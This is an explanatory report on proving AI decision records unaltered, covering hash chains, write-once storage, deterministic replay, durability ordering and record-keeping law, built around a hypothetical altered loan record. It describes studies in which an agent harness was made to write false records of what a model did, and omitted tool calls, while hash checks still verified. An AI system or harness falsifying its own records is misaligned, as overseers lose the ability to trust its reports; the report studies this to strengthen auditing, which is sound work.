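# Write-once audit logs and deterministic replay as proof that AI decision records are unaltered

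## What it takes to show that a decision record is unaltered

A decision record contains the inputs, output and time of one decision by an AI system, along with the versions of the model and the rules around it. Banks, insurers and trading firms keep such records, often because the law requires it, and a supervisor (the public authority that inspects the firm) may ask for them years later. The supervisor then needs reason to believe that the record is the one the system made at the time. Two types of techniques can provide it. Audit logs on write-once storage make a record hard to change, or hard to change unnoticed. Deterministic replay runs the recorded inputs through the same software again to check whether it produces the recorded result.

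Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on consumer loans, and someone with an income of 31,000 applies. The model estimates the probability of repayment at 0.58, which is below the bank's cut-off of 0.60, so the bank refuses. Some months later, someone changes the income in the stored record to 13,000, so that the refusal looks sounder than it was. Two years after the refusal, an examiner asks to see the file.

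The bank can show a database row with an income of 13,000, a probability of 0.58 and a refusal. It can also show its access rules, its backups and perhaps a statement from the head of IT that nobody touches that table. All of this comes from the bank, and an honest bank with an unaltered record would hand over the same kind of material, so the examiner cannot tell the two banks apart. According to *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes an evidence ledger for AI-assisted work in fields such as credit and healthcare, regulators increasingly ask whether an organisation can prove that such a record is intact.

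Close reading misses many alterations. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed one place in each of 115 records of AI agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. The changes were subtle enough that a strong model shown both versions side by side could not pick out the altered one better than chance. Three AI models then read the records one at a time, and the one with the fewest false alarms flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. Human readers, by majority of three, flagged 37% and 10%. Those records were step-by-step accounts of whole runs, with plenty of context that a false detail could contradict. A loan record may have only a dozen fields, so a reader has less to check against, and an income changed to 13,000 would look ordinary.

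### Integrity, completeness and fidelity

A bank that calls its records sound may be making any of three separate claims.

- **Integrity:** the stored record has not changed since the system wrote it. This fails when somebody turns 31,000 into 13,000.
- **Completeness:** every decision the system made has a record. This fails if the database crashes just after the refusal and comes back without it. The applicant holds a refusal letter and the bank holds nothing.
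- **Fidelity:** the record matches what the system in fact received, computed and did. This fails if a fault in the logging code writes 13,000 while the model works from 31,000. Nobody ever changes that record, so it will pass every test for tampering.

(Fidelity stops at the edge of the system. If the applicant overstated the income on the form, a record with the overstated figure is still a faithful one.)

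People often conflate the claim that a log is complete with the claim that it is unaltered. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, lists "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" among six claims that operators commonly make. Financial auditing standards, as Zhao points out, separate the question of whether recorded events happened from the question of whether every event has a record. *Auditable Agents* (2026) applies this separation to AI, with one measure for the share of relevant actions in the record, another for the share of required fields that an auditor can recover, and a third for the strength of the evidence against tampering.

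This separation matters in practice because the usual cryptographic protection covers only integrity. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of an agent that issues a permitted refund of 450 dollars moments before the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of writes. The log uses a hash chain, in which each entry carries a cryptographic link to the one before. After the restart, the chain still verifies because losing the latest entries only shortens it, and nothing in the log shows that the refund's record is missing. Shaw also produced this outcome in an experiment, with a database set to confirm each write before it was safely on disk.

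Zhao proves that if the bank writes its own log and may leave decisions out, no rule that reads only the log can reliably tell whether it is complete. Suppose two histories produce identical logs of 1,000 refusals. In one, the bank made exactly 1,000 refusals; in the other, it made one more and never logged it. The rule must return the same verdict for both, but "complete" would be wrong in the second history and "incomplete" would be wrong in the first, so a rule that never errs has to answer that it cannot decide. Signing the log doesn't help, because the signatures are the same in both histories. A record that the bank does not write can distinguish the two.

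Dai and colleagues tested fidelity by giving a harness (the program that runs an agent, calls tools for it and records what happened) a hash chain over its own record and making it write that record falsely. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in 14 others. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

### Who might change the record

If an intruder breaks into the machine that keeps the log, Schneier and Kelsey's method prevents them from reading earlier entries, or from changing or destroying those entries undetectably. It cannot guarantee that later entries are true. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for agent audit trails, has the same limit. An intruder who controls the host can try to edit, delete or reorder entries, or show different histories to different readers, and no log can guarantee the truth of what the host writes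 from then on.

A database administrator acting alone can alter the loan record without breaking in, because they already have write access and know where the record is. But they do not usually control everything else. If another team holds the signing key or the backups, the administrator cannot make the altered row match its signature or the backup copy. *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening layer for AI agents that design genomes, offers similar protection for its audit log. The software can mix a secret key into the hashes, so that a person who can write to the store but lacks the key cannot forge a log that verifies.

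The operator as a whole, meaning the firm that runs the AI system and holds its records, can alter a record without anyone else's cooperation. Its management can direct the administrator, the keeper of the key and the backup team to change the income, compute new hashes, sign the record again with the genuine key and overwrite the backups. *BioFirewall* acknowledges that in its present release one administration controls both the log and the program that checks it, and can therefore cut the log short, or rewrite it from any point and recompute the chain. To detect this, a second party must hold the latest hash.

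For a supervisor, the main adversary is the operator it is inspecting, such as a bank. The bank and the supervisor both want to stop outside intruders from altering records, but the supervisor also needs to know whether the bank altered them itself. A safeguard that works only if the bank is honest can't show that. This also hurts an honest bank, which can't use such a safeguard to prove that it left its records unaltered.

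Firms have altered records for examiners. In July 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2025) announced settled charges against an investment adviser's former compliance chief over records altered in response to an SEC examination. The records were forms that staff should have filed to request permission before trading. According to Mondaq's *SEC Cites Falsified Compliance Records in Two Recent SEC Settlements With CCOs*, the officer altered about 170 of them, fabricated others and added traders' signatures without their knowledge. The SEC also found that the compliance chief and the president of another adviser, American Portfolios Advisors, had created backdated documents and given them to examiners.

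The SEC's *Wells Fargo Advisors Admits Failing to Maintain Controls and Producing Altered Document* (2014) describes an older case, closer to the loan, in which the brokerage admitted giving investigators an altered document about an internal review of a broker's trading. Reuters' *SEC says ex-Wells Fargo compliance officer altered document* (2014) reports that a compliance officer closed the review in 2010 with no findings and, after the SEC charged the broker in 2012, allegedly changed the document to make the review look more thorough. None of these cases involved an AI system, and they are only the ones that came to light.

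Hsu and Ong (2004) argue in *Fossilization*, an IBM report on trustworthy records, that on the day a firm writes a record, hardly anyone can foresee which change to it would later benefit the firm. They conclude that the danger is later changes, especially by insiders, and that the initial writing of the record can be trusted fairly well. That seems right for one refused applicant. The argument is weaker for a bank that knows from the start that its model turns away too many people from one district, because that bank has a motive to falsify the record on the first day. Software can also omit things without anyone intending it. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified release of SWE-agent, a widely used harness, and in 19 of 28 runs in one set, its saved records lacked tool calls that the model had made.

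### Hashes, signatures, append-only logs and replay

A **cryptographic hash** is a short string of fixed length that a public formula produces from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Finding a second file with the same hash should take more computing than is practical. An examiner who has held the loan record's hash since the day of the refusal can quickly check the record by hashing it again and comparing the results. This check doesn't work if the examiner gets the hash from the bank today, because the bank can alter the record and then compute a new hash for it.

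A **digital signature** uses a pair of keys. The signer computes the signature from the record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. The signature does not prove when the record was signed, so a bank that still has its private key can backdate the version with 13,000 by two years and sign it.

An **append-only log** is a sequence of records that can be added to only at the end. A correction is a new entry that refers to the old one, so both stay visible. In an ordinary system, the logging software enforces this rule, and a person who controls the machine can bypass it by editing the underlying files.

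**Deterministic replay** means running a program again from the same starting state with the same inputs. If the log also records every clock reading and random value the program used, the outputs should match, and a difference means that the log or the program is not what the operator said it was. Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues combined replay with a tamper-evident log in *Accountable Virtual Machines*. Suppose Alice relies on software that runs on Bob's machine. Every message the machine sends includes a signed hash of its log so far, and Alice keeps these hashes. To audit Bob, she requests the full log, checks it against the hashes, and replays it on a known-good copy of the software. The researchers built a prototype and used it to detect several real cheats in the online game Counterstrike. They report that the method can detect all 26 cheats they had downloaded.

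Replay still needs the log because, as Haeberlen and colleagues point out, a machine could record false information in such a way that the replay looks correct. Suppose the person who changed the income also replaced 0.58 with whatever probability the model gives for an income of 13,000. The new record would be consistent and would replay without a fault. Only something fixed at the time and kept out of the bank's reach, like the hashes in Alice's drawer, would expose the change.

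### Preventing a change and detecting one

Write-once storage blocks anyone from changing or erasing a record before a set date. Hashes and signatures only make changes detectable. Anyone with access can still overwrite a value in the record, such as an applicant's income, but the record then no longer matches the hash that somebody else holds.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that the keeper of the log should not be trusted. They consider it impractical to stop the keeper from destroying or altering digital records in its own custody, so they aim to detect tampering instead. Detection works only if someone audits the log. If the keeper knows that no one will audit an entry, it can change that entry without being caught, however good the mathematics.

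The loan file needs both write-once storage and a hash held outside the bank. A mismatch with an old hash shows that the record has changed, but it can't recover the original figure of 31,000. Write-once storage preserves that figure by keeping the original record. If the storage is in the bank's own data centre, however, the examiner must rely mostly on the bank's account of how its staff configured it, and the outside hash can be used to check that account.

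### An audit record and an engineering log

The bank's programmers almost certainly already have a log. It may contain a line such as "score below threshold, application declined", which a developer added to help find bugs. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) explains why such a line is poor evidence. In this architecture, one "plane" decides whether an agent may take an action, and four others enforce the decision on the network, identities, endpoints and data. Each decision produces one evidence record, to which the enforcing planes add what they did.

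An engineering log, on this account, is for a developer who reads it during an incident. Its entries are free text or loosely structured, the code emits them wherever a programmer thought of it, and nothing guarantees that they are complete, consistent or safe from tampering. An audit record is for an outsider who reconstructs the decision long afterwards, perhaps with only part of the system's records to hand. Tallam draws four requirements from this:

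- Every record has the same fields, so an examiner can search and compare them.
- The design of the system produces a record for every decision, whatever individual programmers remembered to log.
- Cryptography makes later changes detectable.
- An examiner with only some of the records can still put bounds on what the system did, and can tell "this record is missing" from "nothing happened here".

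For the loan, the record has to include the income, the model version, the probability, the cut-off and the rule that turned 0.58 into a refusal. The bank cannot produce such a record just by tagging its existing log stream "compliance", though Tallam describes this tagging as the dominant practice in production AI systems.

The second requirement calls for caution because Tallam argues for it from the structure of the design without formally proving it, and a decision that bypasses the design leaves no record. The signatures also come from the component that makes the decisions, which the operator runs, so they would protect against the lone administrator but not against the operator as a whole. The useful safeguard against the operator is a brief provision that an outside party may hold a periodic statement of the latest hash.

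### The path of a record

The record of the refused loan passes through several steps before the examiner sees it. The law determines whether the bank must create the record and how long it must keep it. On the day of the refusal, the bank's software has to write the record durably, so that it survives a crash, before the decision takes effect. A streaming platform, software such as Apache Kafka that stores events in ordered logs and delivers them to many readers, then carries the record to the bank's other systems. One of these is the write-once store, which keeps the record until its retention date. This can conflict with any duty to erase the applicant's personal data. Meanwhile, the bank links the records by their hashes and gives a signed summary of the log, called a checkpoint, to a witness outside its control.

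Two years later, the examiner starts from the record. The examiner reruns the bank's code on the recorded events, using the model's recorded output of 0.58, to check whether the result is a refusal. The examiner then reruns the model on the recorded income of 13,000 to check whether it outputs 0.58. The supervisor can add its own tests that don't rely on the bank's word, and it must combine all the results before it can say which income the model received.

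## What record-keeping law requires

What a firm must keep depends mostly on its line of business. A US broker-dealer, which trades securities for its customers or for itself, must follow a detailed rule on storing electronic records. A US bank that refuses a consumer loan must keep the application and the information used to assess it for 25 months under Regulation B, the federal rule on equal access to credit. An EU bank that uses an AI model to refuse the same loan will come under the logging articles of the AI Act from December 2027, which contain very little about storage. Most record-keeping rules are older than AI decision systems and apply to an AI decision only if it produces a kind of record they already cover.

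### Rule 17a-4 and write-once storage

SEC Rule 17a-4 specifies which records a broker-dealer must preserve and for how long. Broker-dealers must keep blotters (itemised daily lists of purchases and sales) for six years and records of individual orders for three. In 1997 the SEC adopted paragraph (f), on electronic storage, which allowed firms to move these records to electronic media that met certain conditions. The main condition was a format that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as WORM (write once, read many). Some optical disks of the time met this condition physically, because a laser burned the data into a metallic film.

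The SEC hesitated to let firms keep handwritten records as images, because forgeries and alterations are harder to detect in an image than on the original paper. A write-once disk doesn't solve this problem, since it preserves the scan of an order ticket whether or not the ticket was forged. The SEC allowed the images anyway because firms had kept handwritten records on microfilm since 1970, with generally good results.

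In 2003 the SEC accepted storage systems that used integrated hardware and software codes to prevent overwriting during the retention period, and in 2019 it accepted software alone. Vendors can therefore offer suitably configured ordinary disks or cloud storage as meeting the rule.

### The audit-trail alternative

In 2017 five trade associations petitioned the SEC to drop the write-once requirement, arguing that brokers ran costly write-once systems only to comply with it. These systems held static snapshots, while the brokers worked in databases that changed with every transaction. Fidelity Investments, a large broker, commented that examiners rarely asked for the write-once copies, because they are hard to search. The SEC (2022) largely agreed. Its staff usually accept records from a firm's business systems and request the write-once copy only when they suspect an alteration.

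The petitioners wanted the SEC to adopt a general standard like the US futures regulator's, which requires firms to have "appropriate systems and controls" to keep their records authentic and reliable. The SEC refused because it thought such a standard describes a system's design without specifying a result, and adds little to firms' existing duty to keep records. It wanted firms to meet a "specific and testable outcome" by being able to produce the original version of a record that has been modified or deleted.

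Since the compliance date of 3 May 2023, a broker-dealer that keeps electronic records may therefore choose between write-once storage and a complete, time-stamped audit trail. It may also use one method for some records and the other for the rest. The trail has to last as long as the record itself and must include:

1. every change to the record and every deletion, in whole or in part;
2. when each of these actions, and the creation of the record, took place;
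3. which individual took the action, "if applicable";
4. any other information needed to keep the record authentic and reliable (the rule mentions security, signatures and data) and to re-create the original if someone modifies or deletes it.

If this rule covered the loan file, a bank employee could still change the income from 31,000 to 13,000. But the audit trail would have to record the change, when it happened and who made it, and the bank would have to be able to restore the version with 31,000.

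The SEC added the words "if applicable" after a comment on the draft noted that the actor is often an automated process. The rule requires a record of the time of every action, whether by a human or a program, but requires the actor's identity only for individuals. A firm whose AI agents write to its records can therefore meet the identity requirement without naming the agent or its version. An examiner could argue that the agent's identity is "other information needed" for a reliable trail, but the rule does not explicitly require it.

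The SEC also deleted a proposed requirement that the trail allow re-creation of "interim iterations" of a record, after commenters asked about drafts. This second change matters more for AI decisions. A blotter, for example, may change all day as trades come in, but the trail applies only to the daily record that the rule requires. The SEC added that it did not intend the trail to create any new record-keeping duties. So the rule covers the record of an order that a trading model placed, but it covers the model's inputs and score only if they are part of a record that firms must already keep. A firm could comply fully and still have no decision record in the sense used here.

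The SEC designed the audit trail to protect records as well as write-once storage does. It seems to do so against mistaken edits and against a database administrator who cannot alter the trail. The claim of equal protection is much less convincing against the firm as a whole, because the rule lets the firm keep the trail itself and doesn't require an outside copy or hashes. When a firm kept a separate write-once copy, an examiner who suspected an alteration could compare it with the business database. A firm that relies on the audit trail may have only the business system and its backup, which would rule out that comparison.

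### Verification, production and access

Under either option, the system must "verify automatically the completeness and accuracy" of its processes for storing and retaining records. FINRA, the industry body that examines most US brokers, explains in its comparison of the old and new rules, *Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 Amendments*, that the aim is to ensure the system captures an original record completely and accurately when someone adds it. So the check would miss a record that never reaches the store, such as the record of Shaw's refund that was lost in a database crash. The system also needs a backup that can stand in for it, or some other redundancy that gives at least the same access.

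A broker-dealer must promptly give the SEC "legible, true, complete, and current copies" of its records. Its system must be able to export each record and its audit trail both in a form people can read and in one that common software can search and sort. The SEC required both formats, though one commenter thought either should be enough. The SEC reasoned that a printout or PDF of a very large spreadsheet can delay an examination, while an examiner on site who wants a single document may only need a readable copy.

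Other provisions deal with firms that cannot or will not cooperate. The 1997 rule required an outside party with access to the records to promise, in a filing with the firm's examining authority, to help regulators download them. Firms also had to keep the information needed to read their disks up to date, or place it in escrow. The SEC had in mind brokers that had gone out of business, refused to help an investigation or indexed their disks badly. The 2022 amendment ended the escrow option and lets one of the firm's senior executives sign the promise in place of the outside party. The executive must be able to provide the records, directly or through a specialist on the staff. The executive may name up to two deputies and three specialists but remains responsible.

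Under the traditional undertaking, an outside company that holds a broker's records promises to provide "true, correct, complete and current" copies on request. Cloud companies objected that they could not promise this, since the broker controls the system and they only run the servers. They may now promise instead to facilitate the regulator's access as far as they can and not to impede it. This option is available only if the broker can reach its records without the provider's help, so a provider that first has to decrypt them does not qualify.

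These promises all concern access. If an executive promptly hands over an altered record, the executive has kept the promise about downloading, but the firm has breached its duty to furnish true copies. The 2022 amendment also ended the duty to notify the examining authority before using electronic storage and to supply a statement that the storage meets the conditions, so examiners can no longer expect to find that statement on file.

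### The EU AI Act

Most duties in the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing individuals' creditworthiness, which covers the loan model, and pricing life and health insurance. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as machinery and medical devices. The logging duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026, but in June 2026 the parliament voted 423 to 57 to postpone them. The delay was meant to allow the necessary standards and support to be ready first, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* gives the new start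 dates for the logging duties as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it after its release, and letting the firm that uses it watch how it operates (text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping*, 2024). The level of traceability should suit the system's intended purpose.

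The 2024 text of Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not require logs to be immutable or tampering to leave a trace, and it does not mention hashes or signatures. Articles 19, 21 and 26(6) do not add these requirements. Vendors nevertheless present such features as a way to comply with Article 12. TensorTrail's product page, *EU AI Act Article 12*, offers "immutable audit traces" with hash chaining, Merkle roots (single hashes that cover a whole set of records) and signatures. A bank may still have good reasons to buy these features.

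A supervisor could argue that the traceability requirement implies log integrity, because a credit model can't be reliably traced through logs that anyone can rewrite. This reading is plausible, though the bank could answer that the drafters knew how to write such a requirement and didn't. Article 15, on accuracy and cybersecurity, does require resilience against attempts to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, but only attempts by "unauthorised third parties", and the operator is not a third party to its own logs. Technical rules under DORA, the EU law on digital resilience in finance, separately require a bank to protect its logs against tampering and deletion. This protection is meant to guard against intrusion and misuse of data, and these rules also leave the bank in control of its logs.

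Article 12 is also vague about what logs must contain. It sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for faces on a watchlist. Those fields are the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. With no such list for credit models, the bank has to work out from the three purposes whether to log the income, the probability of 0.58 and the cut-off of 0.60. A bank that logged only errors and changes in average performance could at least argue that it had complied.

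Article 19 requires the provider, the firm that develops the system or has it developed and puts it into service under its own name, to keep the logs it controls. Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, the firm that uses the system. A bank that builds and uses its own model is both. The logs must be kept for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. If an authority makes a reasoned request, Article 21 requires the provider to give it access to the logs the provider controls.

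Keeping logs for six months would not be long enough for the refused applicant, whose file the examiner opens after two years. Six months is only the Act's minimum, however, and a credit decision that someone may dispute for years arguably needs a longer "appropriate" period. Financial institutions under EU rules on internal governance must also keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law requires, so that law's retention rules matter more to a bank than the Act's minimum.

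### The logging standards

Technical standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. Once the EU has cited a European standard in its Official Journal, a firm that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act. Two logging standards are in development, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, which refers to the international standard and connects it to the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international text had reached its final draft and the European text the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment. *Artificial intelligence* (DIN, 2026), a project page of the German standards body, also lists the European edition of the international standard as a final draft. The catalogue entry for prEN 18229-1 gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the duties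 begin to apply to credit models.

In ISO/IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility, so how much a firm has to do depends on the verb. Under the draft in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), logging "can include" checks that the log data is accurate, complete and free of tampering. Entries "should" be recorded in a way that ensures data integrity over time. The organisation "shall" identify its requirements for integrity protection and protect the information, but it decides for itself what those requirements are. A bank that assessed its own staff as trustworthy could choose rather weak requirements.

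The same draft is stricter about fidelity. Logging functions "shall" produce logs that accurately represent the events they record, which a harness like the one Dai and colleagues made write false entries would plainly violate. On completeness, the technical documentation must specify, where applicable, how the system handles failures, for example what it does when the memory for logs is full. That at least makes the firm decide in advance whether the model goes on refusing loans while nobody records them. (The final draft may differ from this one on any of these points.)

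CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the enquiry draft of prEN 18229-1, contains a clause on log protection and defines integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness", a definition taken from information-security standards. An accurate and complete record is not necessarily one that has stayed unchanged since it was written, so an operator that reports "log integrity" under the standard may mean either. In the draft, traceability under Article 12 means the ability to reconstruct from the logs a sufficient account of how the system was functioning. An authority or provider should be able to use that account to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A bank could satisfy this for its loan model as a whole without being able to reconstruct one applicant's refusal.

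The draft also requires firms to keep logs for any system that could cause irreversible harm until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For some systems, that would be far longer than six months. The draft also treats an expected change that fails to happen as an event, which gives a firm a basis for logging, for example, that an application came in and no decision followed.

### Trading, medicines and electronic ledgers

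EU investment firms are already subject to a much stricter rule than the AI Act's. Article 72 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565, part of the MiFID II rules on financial markets, requires a firm to store its records so that the authority can readily access them and "reconstitute each key stage of the processing of each transaction". Firms may correct records, but both the correction and the earlier content must be easy to see. It must otherwise be impossible to manipulate or alter the records. The article applies whatever technology the firm uses and does not name a specific one.

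On paper, this combination is close to ideal for an examiner. It directly covers the edit to the income, because a change that hides the earlier figure is a breach whoever made it. MiFID II also requires records of all of a firm's services, activities and transactions, and high-frequency traders must keep accurate, time-sequenced records of every order they place, including cancelled ones. The duty to let the authority reconstitute a transaction is the closest any of these texts comes to requiring replay, but a firm could meet it with good time-stamped records of each stage, without running the code again. The article also doesn't set out how a firm shows that alteration is impossible, which is the difficult part when the firm itself is under suspicion.

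US medicines law adopted audit trails long before the SEC did. Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in force since 1997, sets conditions for electronic records that companies keep under the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails of "operator entries and actions" that create, modify or delete a record, and a change must not obscure what the record contained before. The SEC's proposal for its own audit trail used almost the same phrase, but the SEC removed the reference to operators after the comment about automated processes. Part 11 also requires companies to validate their systems, including for "the ability to discern invalid or altered records". Because this ability is in the company's own system, it helps most against an employee acting alone. The FDA's practice is less strict than the wording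 of Part 11. In guidance from 2003 it said that it would use discretion in enforcing the provisions on validation, audit trails, retention and copies, while it continued to enforce the underlying rules that require the records.

Draft Annex 22 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice for medicines, which the European Commission put out for consultation in July 2025, is unusual because it restricts the model itself. In critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patients' safety, product quality or data integrity, it would allow only models that do not learn during use and that give identical outputs for identical inputs. Generative AI and large language models should not be used in these applications. The loan model would meet the identical-output condition if it always returned 0.58 for the same application. Its output is a probability, but the draft uses "probabilistic"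 for models whose answers may vary from one run to the next. The draft would also have firms put a tested model under configuration control and detect unauthorised changes to it. These provisions are meant to make manufacturing dependable, but they would also make it much easier to check a record by running the model again, because an examiner would have a fixed model and a single correct output to compare with the record.

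The eIDAS Regulation, the EU law on electronic identification and trust services, was amended in 2024 to give electronic ledgers a legal advantage, but it does not require firms to use them. It defines an electronic ledger as a sequence of electronic records that ensures their integrity and the accuracy of their order in time. Under Article 45k, records in a *qualified* ledger enjoy a presumption of integrity and of "unique and accurate sequential chronological ordering". If the bank kept its record of the refusal in a qualified ledger, an applicant who disputed the record's integrity would have to show that somebody had altered it.

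That presumption applies only if one or more qualified trust service providers, companies that a public authority supervises for such work, create and manage the ledger. Article 45l also requires the ledger to establish the origin of its records and make any later change immediately detectable. A bank's own hash-chained database does not qualify, although a court may not reject it as evidence for that reason alone. Among these regimes, only the qualified ledger depends on someone other than the operator for integrity, unless the bank is itself a qualified provider. The presumption covers only the order and integrity of the records. If the bank entered 13,000 on the day of the refusal, the law would presume that the bank entered that figure, not that the figure was correct. If the bank never entered a refusal, the sequence would show no gap.

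The table shows what each regime requires for each of the three claims a bank may make about its records. "None stated" means the provisions named contain no such requirement, though other laws may impose one.

| Regime | Integrity | Completeness | Fidelity | Retention | Duty to reconstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4(f) | Write-once format, or an audit trail | Automatic check of storage processes; SEC rules list the records | True copies on request; no check of a model's computation | Three or six years for most records | The original record, under the audit-trail option |
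| AI Act, Articles 12, 19, 21 and 26(6) | None stated | Events relevant for three purposes | None stated | At least six months; financial firms also follow financial law | None for a single decision; traceability of the system |
| MiFID II, with Article 72 of Regulation 2017/565 | No alteration except visible corrections | All services, activities and transactions | Accurate order records, for high-frequency traders | Five years for orders and transactions | Each key stage of each transaction |
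| 21 CFR Part 11 | Audit trail; earlier content stays visible | Complete copies; other rules decide which records exist | Validation of systems for accuracy | As long as the underlying record | None stated |
| EU GMP Annex 22 (2025 draft) | Detection of unauthorised changes to the model | None stated | Testing of the model before use | Left to other parts of the guide | None stated, but identical inputs must give identical outputs |
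| eIDAS qualified ledger (voluntary) | Later changes detectable; legal presumption | None stated; presumption of order only | Origin of the records only | None stated | None stated |

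## Writing the record before the decision takes effect

The AI Act requires a credit model to record events automatically, but it doesn't specify whether the bank must save the record before sending the refusal. If the bank saves it afterwards, a crash in between can leave a refusal with no record, and the hash chain will still verify, as it did after Shaw's lost refund. Numbering the entries doesn't reveal the loss either. If a crash destroys the last three of 5,000 entries in the loan log, the remaining numbers run from 1 to 4,997 without a gap, and the next decision becomes entry 4,998.

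A party outside the bank that remembered the figure 5,000 could notice the loss but couldn't restore the records. The bank can avoid losing the record of a refusal by writing it before sending the refusal.

### Four steps and the crashes between them

When an application comes in, the bank's software first *decides* to refuse it, because 0.58 is below 0.60. Then it *writes* the record. On an ordinary computer, a write only hands the data to the operating system, which keeps it in memory for a while before storing it. So the software must also *flush* the record, which means telling the operating system to force it onto the disk and waiting for confirmation. Finally, it *answers* by releasing the refusal.

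| Order of steps | Crash falls between | Record after restart | Refusal sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide, write, flush, answer | Decide and write | No | No |
| Decide, write, flush, answer | Write and flush | Perhaps | No |
| Decide, write, flush, answer | Flush and answer | Yes | No |
| Decide, write, answer, flush | Answer and flush | Perhaps | Yes |
| Decide, answer, write, flush | Answer and write | No | Yes |

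If the system writes the record before it sends the answer, an order often called commit before answer, a crash cannot leave a refusal without a record. A crash between the two steps can still leave a record of a refusal that the applicant never received.

Whether a record survives in the "perhaps" rows depends on what crashed. If only the bank's program crashes, the operating system still has the record in memory and stores it a little later. If the whole machine loses power, the record may be gone. A test that only kills programs can therefore make an unsafe order look safe. Shaw describes such a test of Tracekit, an audit system for AI agents that can acknowledge a record either after the write or after the flush. Tracekit lost nothing in 30 kills in each mode, but its developers note that this kind of test can't detect losses in the period before a delayed flush.

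Databases offer the same choice as a setting. PostgreSQL normally confirms a write only after the flush. With asynchronous commit, it confirms earlier, so a database crash can lose writes confirmed in the last few hundred milliseconds. Apache Kafka has comparable acknowledgement settings.

### A receipt with a durability field

Beshane (2026) argues in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that a system cannot guarantee the record if it answers at once and leaves a background task to save it. If the system acknowledges a decision before any write has finished, the evidence for that decision briefly exists only in memory. A crash at that moment erases the evidence, whatever queue or cryptographic proof the system uses. Beshane's earlier version of the same system, RuntimeGuard-AI, had an asynchronous design and published performance figures that the released prototype did not reproduce.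 The second version drops that design.

RuntimeGuard-AI V2 checks each request against a fixed policy, appends a record and returns a signed receipt. The receipt covers the request, the record, the record's sequence number and a field showing whether the record is durable. In buffered mode, the system returns the receipt immediately after the write, with the field set to false. In the two synchronised modes, it waits for the flush before returning the receipt with the field set to true.

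Suppose the bank's letter-printing system, or better still the applicant, keeps the receipt for the refused loan. Two years later, the examiner can ask the bank for the record with the receipt's sequence number. If the bank has no such record and the receipt is marked durable, the bank can't blame an ordinary crash. If the receipt is marked not durable, a crash could explain the missing record, and the examiner learns only that the bank chose to risk losing it.

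The system must also avoid creating gaps itself. If a write or flush fails, it stops accepting new requests, because moving on to the next number would leave a gap. On restart, it removes any incomplete final entry, which can't have a durable receipt. It does not open the log if a complete entry is corrupt or a number is missing in the middle. When a client repeats a request, perhaps because the answer was lost, the system returns the original decision without adding a second record.

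Beshane measured the overhead on one Apple M4 Pro computer, with four worker threads and prompts of 2,048 bytes. Checking the policy alone took about one microsecond.

| Mode | Median time per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Buffered | 142 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Flush for each record | 16 milliseconds | about 242 |

Most of the 16 milliseconds is queueing. The median rose from about 4 milliseconds with one thread to about 32 with eight, while throughput stayed near 243 requests a second. Records are flushed one at a time, at about 4 milliseconds each, so adding threads only makes the queue longer.

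These figures exclude the network and any real AI model, since the test policy was a simple text-matching rule. The durability field is reliable only if the disk is, because some storage confirms a flush that it hasn't completed. A durable record can also be false, because the system accepts the model's identity and the time from the caller without checking them.

### Testing the order under failure

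Beshane measured speed, and Shaw measured whether committing the record before answering keeps records complete when the parts around the recorder fail. Shaw tested Oathpost, a system that decides whether an AI agent may make a given tool call. The agent's software, the client, asks Oathpost's decision service before each call. The service checks the policy, commits the record to a hash chain in PostgreSQL and only then answers. If it can't check the policy or commit the record, it returns an error instead of a decision.

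Shaw defines a complete record by five properties:

1. If a client received a decision, the chain has exactly one record of it, with the same outcome.
2. No request has more than one decision record.
3. Every decision record belongs to a request that somebody sent.
4. The chain verifies.
5. Where the operator has chosen to refuse unrecorded calls, a call runs only after a recorded approval. Where the operator only observes, every call that runs leaves a decision record or a marker for the gap.

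The chain alone can't show whether the first property holds, for the reason given above. The clients therefore kept their own list of every request and answer, and a checking program compared that list with the chain after each run.

Shaw introduced 13 kinds of fault by killing, freezing and stopping the database, cutting and slowing its network connection, filling its storage, and killing the decision service and the programs it relies on. Each kind of fault had five runs, and five more runs had no fault, for a total of 70. In each run the clients sent 30 requests a second for 75 seconds, and most of the faults lasted from the 20th second to the 40th. Of 155,946 requests, 125,112 received a decision, 29,166 an error and 1,668 no answer. All 70 chains verified, and the checker found no returned decision missing from the chain, no request with two records and no record without a request.

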